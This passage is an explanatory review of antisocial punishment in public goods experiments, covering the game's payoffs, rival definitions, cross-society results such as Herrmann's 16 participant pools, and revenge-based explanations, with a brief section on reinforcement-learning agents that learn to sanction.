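# Antisocial punishment: why people and learning agents punish cooperators, and how it gets mistaken for retaliation

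## The public goods game with punishment, and what counts as antisocial

In a public goods game, each member of a group receives some tokens and decides how many to keep and how many to put into a shared pot, which pays out equally to everyone. Suppose four players receive 20 tokens each. Three put in everything, and the fourth, a free rider, puts in nothing. The pot pays each player 24 tokens, so each contributor holds 24 and the free rider holds 44. Players can then pay to reduce one another's earnings, and the free rider spends 3 tokens to take 9 from one of the contributors. That contributor ends the round with 15 tokens and the free rider with 41.

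Economists call it antisocial punishment when a player pays to harm someone who contributed at least as much to the shared good as the punisher did, and prosocial punishment when the target contributed less. For years, research on these games dealt almost entirely with prosocial punishment, often called "altruistic punishment", because it seemed to explain how strangers keep cooperating without courts or contracts. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) drew attention to the punishment of cooperators, which in some of the 16 participant pools studied was heavy enough to cancel the gain in cooperation that punishment otherwise brings. *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games* (Rand and Nowak, 2011) points out that most evolutionary models had excluded antisocial punishment by allowing only cooperators to punish and only defectors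 to be punished.

### The standard game

In the version Herrmann used, which has become a common reference point, four players receive 20 tokens each and choose their contributions simultaneously. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, including those who gave nothing. *Culture and Cooperation* (Gächter, Herrmann and Thöni, 2010) describes the same rule as the experimenter multiplying the pot by 1.6 and splitting it equally.

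The players then see what each of the others contributed. In a second stage, each player may assign between 0 and 10 deduction points to each of the other three. Each point costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3. Everyone decides at the same time, through a computer, and nobody learns who punished them. The same four people play ten rounds together.

Write c<sub>i</sub> for the contribution of player i and p<sub>ij</sub> for the points that i assigns to j. The earnings of player i in one round are then

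π<sub>i</sub> = 20 − c<sub>i</sub> + 0.4 (c<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub> + c<sub>3</sub> + c<sub>4</sub>) − Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> p<sub>ij</sub> − 3 Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> p<sub>ji</sub>

The first two terms are the tokens that i keeps, and the third is i's income from the pot. The fourth is what i spends on punishing others, and the last is what i loses to punishment by others.

In this version of the opening round, a contributor does the punishing. A, B and C contribute 20 each, D contributes 0, and A assigns 3 points to D.

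| Player | Kept | From the pot | Spent on punishing | Lost to punishment | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 24 | 3 | 0 | 21 |
| B | 0 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| C | 0 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| D | 20 | 24 | 0 | 9 | 35 |

D still earns the most, and A, who did the punishing, earns the least. D also still earns more than by contributing. If D had contributed 20 like the others and nobody had punished anyone, all four would have earned 32. Before punishment, free riding gains D 12 tokens over that, so the group must take away more than 12 to make it unprofitable, which requires at least 5 points. Three points from one contributor are not enough, but two each from A, B and C would be, leaving D with 26.

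In the opening example, A's and D's punishments are identical in the payoff formula, since each player spends 3 tokens and destroys 9. They differ only in what the punisher and the target had contributed beforehand, so any measure of antisocial punishment needs a record of contributions as well as harm.

Differences in parameters between experiments can change whether punishment deters. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, whose design the later work adapted, used the same endowment, group size and return from the pot. But each punishment point removed a tenth of the target's first-stage earnings, and the price rose from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten. Under those rules, A's 3 points would cost A 4 tokens and cut D's earnings from 44 to 30.8, just below the 32 that D could have had by contributing. The punishment would therefore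 deter D, which the same 3 points fail to do in the game above. Cheung (2012), in *New Insights into Conditional Cooperation and Punishment from a Strategy Method Experiment*, kept the price of 1 token for 3 but used groups of three and added a floor so that punishment by others could not push anyone's earnings below zero.

### Why a selfish player would do neither

A player who cares only about tokens contributes nothing in a single round, because each contributed token returns only 0.4 to that player, a net loss of 0.6 whatever the others do. But the same token produces 1.6 for the group. If all four players contribute everything, they earn 32 tokens each, compared with 20 if they all keep everything.

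If everyone is selfish, adding the punishment stage should change nothing. Players have already contributed when the second stage begins, so a player who assigns a deduction point loses a token and gains nothing. A selfish player therefore assigns none. Players who foresee this at the first stage expect no punishment and contribute nothing, just as they would without the second stage. The result is the same if the game is repeated a known number of times. In a ten-round game, no one contributes or punishes in the tenth round, because no later round follows. Nothing done in the ninth round can then affect the tenth, so no one contributes or punishes in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

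Fehr and Gächter set out this argument to test it. It assumes that all players want only their own money and can reason backwards, and that each knows this of the others. Their participants behaved quite differently. When the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round, so that punishers could expect almost no personal benefit later, average contributions were 3.7 tokens without punishment and 11.5 with it. In groups that stayed together, 82.5 percent of players contributed their whole endowment in the final round with punishment, while 53 percent of the same people contributed nothing in the final round without it.

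Once a few people are willing to punish at a loss, even a selfish player may have reason to contribute. If D expects 5 punishment points for giving nothing, D does better by giving 20, because 44 − 15 = 29 is less than 32. The margin is only 3 tokens, so if D also expects a single point for contributing fully, both choices pay 29 and the incentive is gone. Small amounts of antisocial punishment can therefore do a lot of damage, at least where the punishment of free riders is only just strong enough to make contributing worthwhile.

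Antisocial punishment is also harder to explain than the punishment of free riders. A contributor who punishes a free rider might gain from larger contributions in later rounds. A free rider who punishes a contributor is targeting a source of their own income, since in the standard game each full contribution by someone else earns them 8 tokens a round.

### Rival yardsticks for "antisocial"

Researchers agree that the term has to do with punishing people who cooperate, but they measure cooperation against different things.

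Herrmann compares the target's contribution with the punisher's. From the punisher's point of view, a target who gave less was free riding on the punisher's contribution, while one who gave as much or more behaved at least as well as the punisher. Punishment is antisocial when the target gave at least as much as the punisher.

An alternative definition compares the target's contribution with the group's, regardless of what the punisher gave. Economists who use this definition usually speak of "perverse" punishment, a term that Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, in *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning*, applied to the punishment of high contributors. Fu and Putterman, in *Appendix to When is Punishment Harmful to Cooperation?*, call punishment normal if the target gave less than the group average in that round and perverse if the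 target gave the average or more.

Andrews (2024) observes in *Who punishes?* that both of these are relative, so a contribution of 8 tokens can look generous in one group and stingy in another. Andrews uses fixed classes instead: giving 0 tokens is defection, 1 to 9 is a low contribution, 10 to 19 is a high one, and 20 is a full one. Rand and Nowak use only fixed labels. In their model, a player who joins the game either cooperates or defects, and antisocial punishment means non-cooperators punishing cooperators.

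The choice can change whether the same act counts as antisocial. If A contributes 20, B 14, C 6 and D 0, the group average is 10.

| Act | Against the punisher's own contribution | Against the group average | By fixed class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A punishes D | Prosocial | Normal | Full contributor punishes defector |
| D punishes A | Antisocial | Perverse | Defector punishes full contributor |
| D punishes C | Antisocial | Normal | Defector punishes low contributor |
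| A punishes B | Prosocial | Perverse | Full contributor punishes high contributor |

D gave nothing and C gave a little, so when D punishes C, the punishment is antisocial if C is compared with D. It is normal if C is compared with the group, because C gave less than the average. The results reverse when A punishes B, who gave less than A but well above the average.

The disagreement hardly matters for comparing whole societies. Across the 16 participant pools, Fu and Putterman found a rank correlation of 0.93 between the share of punishment that was antisocial and the share that was perverse. It matters more for predicting how punishment affects its target. In their pooled estimates, low contributors raised their next contribution by about 0.6 tokens for each punishment point from someone who had given more than they had, and by about 0.2 tokens for each point from someone who had given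 no more, as when D punishes C. Players who had given the average or more cut their next contribution by nearly 0.4 tokens for each point from someone who had given no more than they had. This makes sense because players knew where they stood in the group but could only guess who had punished them.

Ties cause a further difficulty. Under Herrmann's definition, a complete free rider who punishes another has punished antisocially, although the target contributed nothing. This matters because Andrews found in the same data that complete free riders punished each other more often than they punished cooperators. Not all later studies count ties. *The cost of noise*, a study of punishment under uncertainty, calls punishment antisocial only when the target gave strictly more than the punisher.

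Ties have the greatest effect when there are only two moves. If players can only cooperate or defect, the comparison with the punisher's own contribution makes three of the four pairings antisocial: a defector punishing a cooperator, a cooperator punishing a cooperator, and a defector punishing a defector. Under Rand and Nowak's wording, only the first counts. A high rate of antisocial punishment based on that comparison may therefore include many cases of defectors punishing each other, which is worth checking before reading the rate as hostility to cooperation.

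*Justine Effect* (Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues, 2014) describes antisocial punishment more narrowly still, as the punishment of those who contribute the most in the group. Of the players in the table above, only A would qualify as a target. When a writer uses "antisocial" without saying what the target's contribution is compared with, it is safest to assume the punisher's own contribution.

None of these benchmarks shows why someone punished. Cheung asked each participant in advance how they would punish under every possible combination of the other two players' contributions, which shows how they would treat the same target if that target gave more or less. Low contributors did punish people who gave as much as they did or more, but remarkably few of them specifically targeted the higher contributors. Punishment can therefore meet the definition of antisocial even if the target's generosity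 didn't prompt it.

### Retaliation and first strikes

Retaliation is harm done because of an earlier harm. A first strike is harm to a player who had not harmed the actor. Both terms depend on what happened between the players before the act rather than on their contributions, so each can overlap with antisocial punishment. For this reason, Rand and Nowak keep the ideas apart and study punishment aimed at cooperators, "rather than explicit retaliation".

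Suppose A punishes D in round one for giving nothing, and in round two D punishes A, who has again given 20. D's act is antisocial by every criterion above. It is also retaliation if D punished A because of A's earlier punishment. If D would have punished A anyway, the act isn't retaliation, but a measure based only on the order of events will still count it as retaliation.

Suppose instead that D, not knowing who was responsible, punishes B, who had not punished D. This is a first strike against B, but it is also misdirected retaliation, because D is responding to the earlier harm. Such mistakes are easy to make in the standard game because it hides punishers' identities. Fehr and Gächter also listed the other players' contributions in random order each round, so nobody could track an individual across rounds. In games that reveal the punisher, researchers often use the term counter-punishment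 for punishing that player in return. In *Retaliation and the role for punishment in the evolution of cooperation*, Wolff builds an evolutionary model in which such retaliation can arise.

A complete log of who harmed whom is enough to tell whether an act was a first strike. Showing that an act was retaliation also requires knowing what the actor would have done without the earlier harm.

### Learning to punish by trial and error

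Software agents can also play these games, and many learn to by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. In each round the agent observes something about the game, such as the four contributions, and chooses an action, such as assigning 3 points to D. It then receives a reward, a number chosen by the designer, which here is the tokens earned in that round. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually by giving each action a probability. Training adjusts the policy to make actions followed by higher rewards more likely, and most methods count rewards from later rounds too. An agent that always repeated its best move so far would never discover a better one, so designers commonly have it make some decisions at random. The share of random decisions is called the exploration rate.

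Assigning deduction points is a sanctioning action, a move that lowers another player's payoff and usually the punisher's own. The agent doesn't need to be told that the move is a punishment or what it is for. Whether it keeps using the move depends on the payoffs that follow. If A spends 3 tokens on punishing D and the game ends there, A has lost 3 tokens, and training makes the move rarer. If D responds by contributing 20 tokens in the next round, A gets 8 tokens from the pot, a net gain of 5, and the move becomes more common. The agent must also be able to see contributions to learn to single out free riders.

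Exploration adds some punishment that the agent has not learned. At an exploration rate of 10 percent, the agent makes about one in ten decisions at random. If the group consists mainly of cooperators, most of the random punishments will fall on cooperators. Counts taken during training therefore include both random and learned punishment. Researchers can separate the two by switching exploration off and watching the trained agent play.

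## How much people punish cooperators in different societies

Before 2008, most experiments on punishment in public goods games took place in the United States and Western Europe. In those with fixed groups and similar rules, punishment always raised contributions. Herrmann tested whether people elsewhere would behave the same way by running one experiment in 16 participant pools, from Boston and Copenhagen to Minsk, Chengdu and Muscat.

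The participants, 1,120 undergraduates, played ten rounds of the standard game with the punishment stage and ten without it, for real money. They were similar in age, came from middle-class or upper-middle-class families and usually didn't know one another. Herrmann chose similar participants because a difference between a pool of students and a pool of older workers, for example, could have come from age or income instead of from the society around them.

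### Punishment of free riders and of cooperators

Students in every pool paid to punish free riders. In Boston, they spent an average of 2.74 tokens punishing a group member who had given 11 to 20 tokens less than they had, and 0.96 tokens punishing one who had given 1 to 10 less. Both averages include students who spent nothing. Herrmann found only weak evidence that the pools differed in how hard they punished free riders (p = 0.059), after controlling for the gap in contributions, the round and the students' backgrounds.

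The pools differed much more in antisocial punishment. Students in Boston and Melbourne spent the least on it, and students in Athens and Muscat spent the most. In some pools, antisocial punishment was as harsh as the punishment of free riders. In the 2008 data, it ranged from 6 percent of punishments in Melbourne to 48 percent in Muscat, according to Kuběna and colleagues.

Even so, Andrews used the same data and found no city where students who gave more received more punishment. Andrews estimated the targeting slope, the change in punishment received for each extra token the target contributed. In general, each extra token brought between 0.05 and 0.10 less punishment. Riyadh and Muscat showed no significant relationship in either direction. Athens ranked second for antisocial punishment, yet high contributors there still received less punishment than low contributors.

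### What punishment did to contributions

The table lists the 16 pools from least to most antisocial punishment. Contributions are averages over ten rounds, out of a possible 20 tokens.

| Pool | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
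| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |

Without punishment, the pools in the top half of the table contributed an average of about 8.7 tokens, and those in the bottom half 8.5. With punishment, the averages were 15.8 and 10.0. Students in Muscat contributed a little more than students in Boston when nobody could punish, but little more than half as much when everybody could. The results are therefore hard to explain by some societies simply being more cooperative than others.

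Herrmann found that punishment raised contributions at least weakly significantly in 11 of the 16 pools and did not change them significantly in the other five. Without punishment, contributions fell over the ten rounds in almost every pool. With it, they held steady in about half the pools and rose in the rest. Steady contributions could still be low. In Athens, students contributed an average of 5.7 tokens, or 29 percent of what they had.

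### Four correlations and a regression

Herrmann summarises the relationship between antisocial punishment and cooperation with rank correlations, which compare the order of the pools on one measure with their order on another. A correlation of −1 means that the two orders are exactly reversed.

The correlation between antisocial punishment and average contributions in the rounds with punishment is −0.90. This is very strong for data on human behaviour, but it doesn't show what causes the relationship. People might contribute less because others punish contributors, or the same kinds of groups might both contribute little and punish contributors.

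The correlation between antisocial punishment and the gain in contributions from allowing punishment is −0.76. This is better evidence because it compares each pool with its own contributions when punishment was impossible, so a tendency to contribute little under any rules would not by itself produce the correlation.

The third correlation, −0.87, is between antisocial punishment and how strongly free riders responded to being punished. For each pool, Herrmann estimated how much people who had given less than their group's average raised their next contribution for each punishment point they received. They raised it less in pools with more antisocial punishment, possibly because they expected to be punished even if they contributed. Herrmann also suggests that people may differ in how ashamed they feel when others punish them for giving little.

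Pools that went on to spend more on antisocial punishment had already contributed less in the first round with punishment (a correlation of −0.78), before anyone in that part of the experiment had been punished. Some of the difference in contributions therefore can't be a response to punishment received, though it could still depend on whether people expected punishment.

Groups with more unequal contributions also offer more chances to punish in unusual ways, which could produce part of the pattern. Fu and Putterman looked at chances to punish someone who had given less than the group average but at least as much as the punisher. These made up 11.8 percent of all chances to punish in the more antisocial pools and 5.8 percent in the others. But opportunity alone doesn't explain the difference, because students in the more antisocial pools also used a larger share of these chances, 28.5 percent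 compared with 16.5 percent.

Herrmann also compared individual groups, leaving out the few in which contributions never varied. For the remaining 273 groups, the fitted equation is

average contribution in rounds 2 to 10 = 5.06 + 0.78 × (contribution in round 1) + 0.52 × (punishment of free riders) − 2.25 × (antisocial punishment)

where every term is a group average. Take two groups that both start at 10 tokens and assign an average of 1 point to free riders. If one has no antisocial punishment, the equation predicts contributions of about 13.4 tokens. If the other has an average of 1 point of antisocial punishment, it predicts about 11.1.

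When Herrmann controlled for participant pool, so that only groups within the same pool were compared, the coefficient on antisocial punishment shrank from −2.25 to −1.26. Other differences between the pools therefore account for a good part of the first figure. The smaller coefficient is still more than twice the size of the one on punishing free riders, which was 0.48 in the same model. Groups with more antisocial punishment contributed less even within a single city.

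The within-city figure isn't a clean measure of the damage either, because a hostile player may both contribute little and punish those who contribute. That player's low contributions reduce the group average, so the regression would show a negative coefficient even if the others never reacted to the punishment.

### Civic norms and the rule of law

To explain why the pools differed, Herrmann used two measures of their countries. The first, which Herrmann calls norms of civic cooperation, comes from the World Values Survey. Residents rated how justifiable they found tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging on public transport, on a scale where 10 means never justifiable. The countries in the experiment scored between 6.91 and 9.79, nearly the whole range among the 81 countries with data. The second, a rule-of-law index, combines information on courts, police, contract enforcement and crime.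 On its scale from −2.5 to 2.5, the countries in the experiment ranged from −1.23 to 1.96.

Students from countries with stronger civic norms punished free riders harder and cooperators less. Students from countries with a stronger rule of law also punished cooperators less, but they didn't punish free riders significantly more or less. With both measures in the same regression, the coefficients for antisocial punishment were −0.74 for civic norms and −0.62 for the rule of law. The regression was a Tobit, a model designed for data with many zeros, so a one-point rise in the civic norms score doesn't translate directly into 0.74 fewer punishment points.

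Herrmann concluded from these data that people used informal punishment most productively in countries where the courts and police worked well. This runs against the common view that informal punishment substitutes for courts and police where they work badly.

### What student pools can't show about causes and nations

The regressions on civic norms and the rule of law use many thousands of punishment decisions, but each measure has only one value per country. The 16 pools supply at most 15 separate values of each measure, because Zurich and St. Gallen are both in Switzerland. Herrmann's standard errors allow for members of a group influencing one another, but not for whatever all the students in a country have in common, so they probably make the results look more certain than they are.

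With so few countries, it's also hard to separate the possible explanations. Herrmann found that antisocial punishment varied with many other indicators, including a widely used measure of how individualist or collectivist a society is. Countries with effective courts also tend to differ from others in wealth, history and much else. The students weren't randomly assigned to legal systems, so the experiment can't show that improving the courts would reduce antisocial punishment.

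Choosing similar students makes the pools easier to compare, but it leaves out most of each population, so the pools don't represent nations. The Muscat participants, for example, were undergraduates, and older or poorer Omanis might have played differently.

The difference between societies may depend on repeated play. In *The Behavioural Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation in WEIRD and Non-WEIRD Societies*, Weber, Beranek and colleagues (2021) had 360 students in the United States, the United Kingdom, Morocco and Turkey play a punishment game in groups of four. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) The students played only one round, so nobody could take revenge later or punish to influence future contributions. Weber and colleagues found similar levels of antisocial punishment in all four countries, although they had expected more in Morocco and Turkey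 because of the 2008 results.

The students in the United States and the United Kingdom did expect others to contribute more, and they contributed more themselves. They were also more likely to expect punishment for free riding. This fits the gap that Herrmann found in the first round, before anyone had experienced punishment. Two of the experiments took place in Nottingham and Istanbul, where levels of antisocial punishment differed widely in the 2008 data. The contrast suggests that the differences may develop as a group keeps playing, perhaps through revenge, which Herrmann considered a likely motive.

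Punishment was also weaker in Weber's game, where each token spent took 2 tokens from the target instead of 3, so repetition wasn't the only change. Weber and colleagues also cite earlier one-round experiments that found antisocial punishment in Russia but a negligible amount in Switzerland. Repetition probably matters, but it may not be the whole explanation.

### When the lowest contribution decides

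Changing how the public good works can make a large difference even among students at the same university. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, chose Valencia because earlier experiments had found a lot of antisocial punishment in southern Europe. They assigned 116 students to one of two games, both with groups of four and 50 tokens per player. In the first, as in the standard game, the pot depended on the sum of the contributions. In the second, it depended only on the smallest:

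standard game: earnings = 50 − own contribution + 0.5 × (sum of all contributions)

lowest-contribution game: earnings = 50 − own contribution + 2 × (lowest contribution)

If everyone gives the same amount, players earn the same in both games. If three players give 50 tokens and the fourth gives nothing, the free rider in the standard game earns 125 and the others earn 75. In the lowest-contribution game, the fourth player earns 50 and the others earn nothing. The fourth player would have earned 100 by giving 50 too, so giving nothing lowered everyone's earnings, including their own. A low contribution in this game is therefore more likely to come from caution, or from a belief that somebody else will give little, than from greed.

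The students played 20 rounds without punishment and then, to their surprise, another 20 with it. In both games, they could spend 2 tokens to take away 6. Fatas and Mateu counted punishment as antisocial if the target had given more than the punisher. By that measure, students punished antisocially in 32.9 percent of possible cases in the standard game and 7.6 percent in the lowest-contribution game. The average number of points was 0.74 in the standard game and 0.27 in the lowest-contribution game. Punishment of lower contributors didn't differ significantly between the games.

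Without punishment, the groups produced 41 percent of the maximum public good in the standard game and 53 percent in the lowest-contribution game. With punishment, they produced 60 and 83 percent. After subtracting the cost of punishment, 11 of the 15 groups in the standard game earned less than they had without it, while 11 of the 14 groups in the lowest-contribution game earned more. Players who had given more than the rest of their group cut their contributions in the standard game but maintained them in the lowest-contribution game, even though giving more than the lowest contributor earned them nothing.

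Antisocial punishment became rare when Fatas and Mateu changed one line of the instructions, so its rate in a city isn't the same in every game. They ran the experiment only in Valencia, though, so we don't know whether students in Athens or Muscat would respond the same way.

### Who gets punished in a group of twelve

Kuběna and colleagues ran the game in Prague with groups of twelve, because groups of four give little chance to see whether people treat the most generous member differently from other generous members. They reshuffled the groups every round so that nobody could build up a grudge against a particular person. Most of the 118 participants were students. They played six rounds with punishment and six without, and punishment nearly doubled the average contribution, from 6.11 to 11.86 Czech crowns out of 20.

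Overall, people who gave less received more punishment, with a correlation of −0.665 between contribution rank and points received. But among contributions in the top quarter of the group, the correlation was positive, at 0.254. Punishment received therefore forms a U shape when plotted against contribution rank. People ranked around ninth out of twelve, counting up from the lowest contributor, received the least punishment. Kuběna and colleagues found the rise at the top in eight of the ten groups and named it the "Justine effect", after the virtuous and unlucky heroine of a novel by the Marquis de Sade.

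The rise was small in absolute terms. The highest contributors received 0.31 punishment points on average, compared with 0.16 for those between them and the middle of the group. The average for all players was about 1.6 points, so even the most generous were punished much less than the average player. The punishment of top contributors also came from a minority of players. Kuběna and colleagues classified 25 of the 118 players as malicious, and 15 of these punished the top contributor at least once.

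Their criterion differs from Herrmann's, so the 25 players can't be compared directly with the rates in the 2008 data. They counted a player as malicious if the player punished someone who contributed more than the group's median and punished higher contributors more than lower ones, regardless of the player's own contribution. The result still qualifies what Andrews found, because a targeting slope estimated over all contributions can be negative even when people punish the very highest contributors more than those just below them.

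### Hundreds of versions of the game

Most experiments change only one or two rules. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features at once, including group size, the number of rounds, the price of punishment and whether players could chat. They recruited 7,100 people online and tested 360 conditions, comparing games that allowed punishment with otherwise identical games that didn't.

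To compare such different games, they measured how much of the possible gain from cooperation each group achieved:

normalised efficiency = (group's earnings − earnings if nobody contributes) / (earnings if everybody contributes everything − earnings if nobody contributes)

In the standard game, where the two benchmarks are 20 and 32 tokens per player, a group whose members average 26 scores 0.5. A group that averages 17 after paying for punishment scores −0.25, because its members end up with less than if nobody had contributed or punished.

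On average, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 percent of what players had, but lowered efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63 because it cost more than the extra cooperation was worth. The effect on efficiency varied widely across settings, from a 43 percent gain to a 44 percent loss. The largest gain is less certain than the largest loss. It comes from the first wave, in which Alsobay and colleagues ran each condition only once, so they had to group similar settings to estimate it. In the second wave, they chose settings at random and ran each one 8 to 12 times, and the effect ranged from a 29 percent gain to a 44 percent loss.

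Chat was by far the most useful feature for predicting how well groups with punishment would do, and groups that could chat did better. Longer games made punishment more effective only if players could chat. The damage done per coin spent hardly helped predict the outcome, which is surprising because it matters so much for deterring a selfish free rider. Alsobay and colleagues caution that their model may have missed a real effect.

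Alsobay and colleagues recruited nearly all their participants through one platform, where they accepted only people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. Punishment can therefore help or do serious harm within a fairly similar population, depending on the rules of the game. Alsobay and colleagues didn't compare societies, so their results don't contradict the differences Herrmann found between them. But the results are a reason not to judge a society's character from one version of the game.

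Alsobay and colleagues report what happens when players are able to punish, but they don't separate antisocial punishment from other punishment by sorting it according to what the punisher and the target had contributed. A 44 percent loss could mean that players punished cooperators, or that they punished free riders so heavily that the cost outweighed the benefit. The researchers suggest that chat may have helped by reducing arbitrary or retaliatory punishment, but they didn't test this. They released the raw data, including 15,471 punishment decisions, so others could try to find out how much of the loss came from punishing cooperators.

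## Why people punish cooperators: revenge and the other explanations

The most familiar explanation for antisocial punishment is revenge, meaning retaliation out of a wish to get even. Free riders who have lost money to punishment may want to hit back at cooperators, because people who contributed more are the most likely to have punished them. They can do this without objecting to cooperation itself. Herrmann thought revenge was a likely motive in most of the 16 participant pools, but also listed others, such as a desire to dominate, resentment of people who seem too good, and a wish to make everyone behave alike.

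### Revenge against an unknown punisher

To test for revenge, Herrmann estimated how the punishment points a player assigned in one round depended on the points they had received in the previous round. The regression controlled for the punisher's and the target's contributions. Without those controls, it might have shown only that low contributors are punished often and also often punish antisocially, whatever their reasons.

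Across all pools combined, players who had received more punishment went on to engage in more antisocial punishment, and the effect was highly significant. When Herrmann estimated the effect separately for each pool, it was positive and highly significant in seven, positive and weakly significant in two, positive but not significant in six, and negative but not significant in one.

This test has limits because the game hides punishers' identities. A free rider such as D can only guess which high contributor punished them, and may retaliate against the wrong one. *Homo homini lupus?* (Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson, 2013), a review of research on antisocial punishment, describes such revenge as blind.

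The regression doesn't require D to guess correctly, because it counts the punishment of anyone who gave at least as much as D. But this also means it can't distinguish revenge on a suspected punisher from a bad mood that makes D punish everybody more. Some groups may also be more hostile than others throughout the game, so their members would both receive and assign more punishment. This could look like revenge unless the regression controlled for differences between groups.

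### Punishment with nothing to avenge

Some antisocial punishment happens before anyone has been harmed. Sylwester and colleagues note that players in the 2008 experiment occasionally punished cooperators in the first round. Weber's participants also punished antisocially in all four countries, in a one-round game that ruled out revenge for earlier punishment.

Gächter and Herrmann used one-round games to compare Russian and Swiss participants, measuring each person's cooperation against the group average. According to Sylwester and colleagues, the Russians punished cooperators more, and people in both countries accurately predicted how much antisocial punishment there would be. Allowing punishment raised contributions in Switzerland. It lowered them in Russia, mostly because the top contributors gave less, presumably expecting others to punish them.

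Players in these games all assign punishment points at the same moment, so free riders who expect cooperators to punish them can punish the cooperators pre-emptively. This would be close to revenge, but it would respond to expected punishment rather than punishment already received.

Reshuffling the groups every round also prevents players from deliberately striking back at the person who punished them. Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak (2022), in *The cost of noise*, did this with 320 people from 41 countries, who played 20 rounds online. Players who had received more punishment in one round still punished more antisocially in the next, even though they were in a new group.

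Players who had received more punishment also punished lower contributors more, and by almost the same amount. The coefficients on punishment received were 0.032 for antisocial punishment and 0.033 for prosocial punishment. Players trying to hit back at whoever had punished them would concentrate on high contributors, so the result fits general anger better than targeted revenge. The effect was modest. Receiving ten units of punishment raised antisocial punishment by about as much as a two-unit drop in the target's contribution, out of a possible 10.

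### A challenge to the revenge account

*Punishment Strategies across Societies* (2021), a paper in the journal *Games*, disputes the revenge account using Herrmann's data and a new experiment. Its first argument is that, among the eight pools with the most antisocial punishment, the effect in Herrmann's regression was significant at the 5 percent level only in Samara and Seoul. The effect was also significant in Boston, Nottingham, Bonn, Zurich and St. Gallen, where people seldom punished cooperators. The paper concludes that revenge may explain the behaviour in only two cities.

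That conclusion is too strong, because an effect that isn't significant in one pool may still exist. Fifteen of the 16 estimates were positive. If earlier punishment had no effect and each estimate were equally likely to be positive or negative, 15 or more would be positive only about once in 4,000 tries. Revenge may also be harder to detect where antisocial punishment is common. In Muscat, nearly half of all punishments came from someone who had given no more than the target, so a punished free rider had less reason to suspect the cooperators.

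Still, the pattern makes it harder to explain the differences between cities by revenge. If people in Athens and Muscat punished cooperators so often mainly because they were more vengeful, the link with punishment they had received earlier should be especially clear there.

The new experiment involved 192 students at the University of Haifa, who played six rounds with punishment and then six without. Seventy-two students stayed in fixed groups, while the other 120 never met the same person twice. If low contributors were taking revenge on suspected punishers, they should have punished cooperators less when the groups changed. Students spent almost the same amount on punishing cooperators in both conditions. They spent more on punishing free riders in the changing groups, at 1.29 units per opportunity compared with 0.72.

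The comparison of spending to punish cooperators uses 18 fixed groups but only five sessions with changing groups. Each of those sessions counts as one observation because everyone in it eventually influences everyone else. The difference had a p-value of 0.11, which doesn't establish that spending was equal in the two conditions. Salahshour's experiment suggests that people may also take revenge on strangers.

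The Haifa students' punishment of cooperators did not depend on the punishment they had received in the previous round, in either condition, which is stronger evidence against the revenge account. But the experiment was smaller and shorter than Herrmann's or Salahshour's, so it was less likely to detect a small effect.

The third argument is that most people who punished higher contributors weren't free riders seeking revenge. Only 3.1 percent of students in the fixed groups and 5.3 percent in the changing groups punished cooperators and nobody else. Most people who punished higher contributors also punished lower ones, and the paper calls these people "norm-keepers". They typically gave about half of what they had.

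But someone who gives 10 tokens can lose money when someone who gives 20 punishes them, and can resent it as much as a free rider would. The same person may also punish one player for giving too little and another out of revenge. The paper's figures for Zurich suggest this. When players had just been punished, the share who punished only higher contributors was 14 percentage points larger than when they had not. In Haifa, the share who punished both higher and lower contributors was 8 points larger.

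### When players know who punished them

Experimenters can study revenge more directly by letting players know who punished them. In an experiment that Nikiforakis published in 2008, a second punishment stage let players punish only those who had just punished them, and many did. Sylwester and colleagues report that the threat of counter-punishment made people much less willing to punish free riders, and that cooperation fell sharply.

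There was about as much antisocial punishment in the first stage as in the ordinary game. This is surprising if most antisocial punishment is blind revenge, because three changes should have reduced it in that stage. Free riders could punish the actual punisher immediately instead of guessing at a target in the next round. There was less punishment of free riders to avenge, and anyone who punished a cooperator risked punishment in return.

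People who had received antisocial punishment were more likely to strike back than free riders who had been punished for giving little. Much of the revenge in this game was therefore taken by cooperators against people who had attacked them, and an observer who saw only the second stage could easily misjudge who attacked first.

Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007) varied what players knew before a second round of punishment. Some learned everything about who had punished whom, some learned only who had punished them, and others learned only what punishment other players had received. Contributions fell in the first two conditions but held steady in the third, where players couldn't identify their own punishers. All three conditions included the second round, so the decline came from the chance to take revenge.

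In Cinyabuguma's experiment, players learned only how much punishment had gone to people above, at or below the average contribution. The second stage then had no significant effect on contributions, which again suggests that this stage does the most harm when players can take revenge on the particular people who punished them.

People may also care why someone punished them. Muñoz-Herrera and Nikiforakis, in *Experimental evidence shows that ulterior motive attribution drives counter-punishment*, trace counter-punishment to the belief that the punisher had a hidden motive. A free rider who sees the punishment as a fair response to giving nothing has less reason to retaliate than one who suspects the punisher of trying to get ahead.

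### Standing in the group

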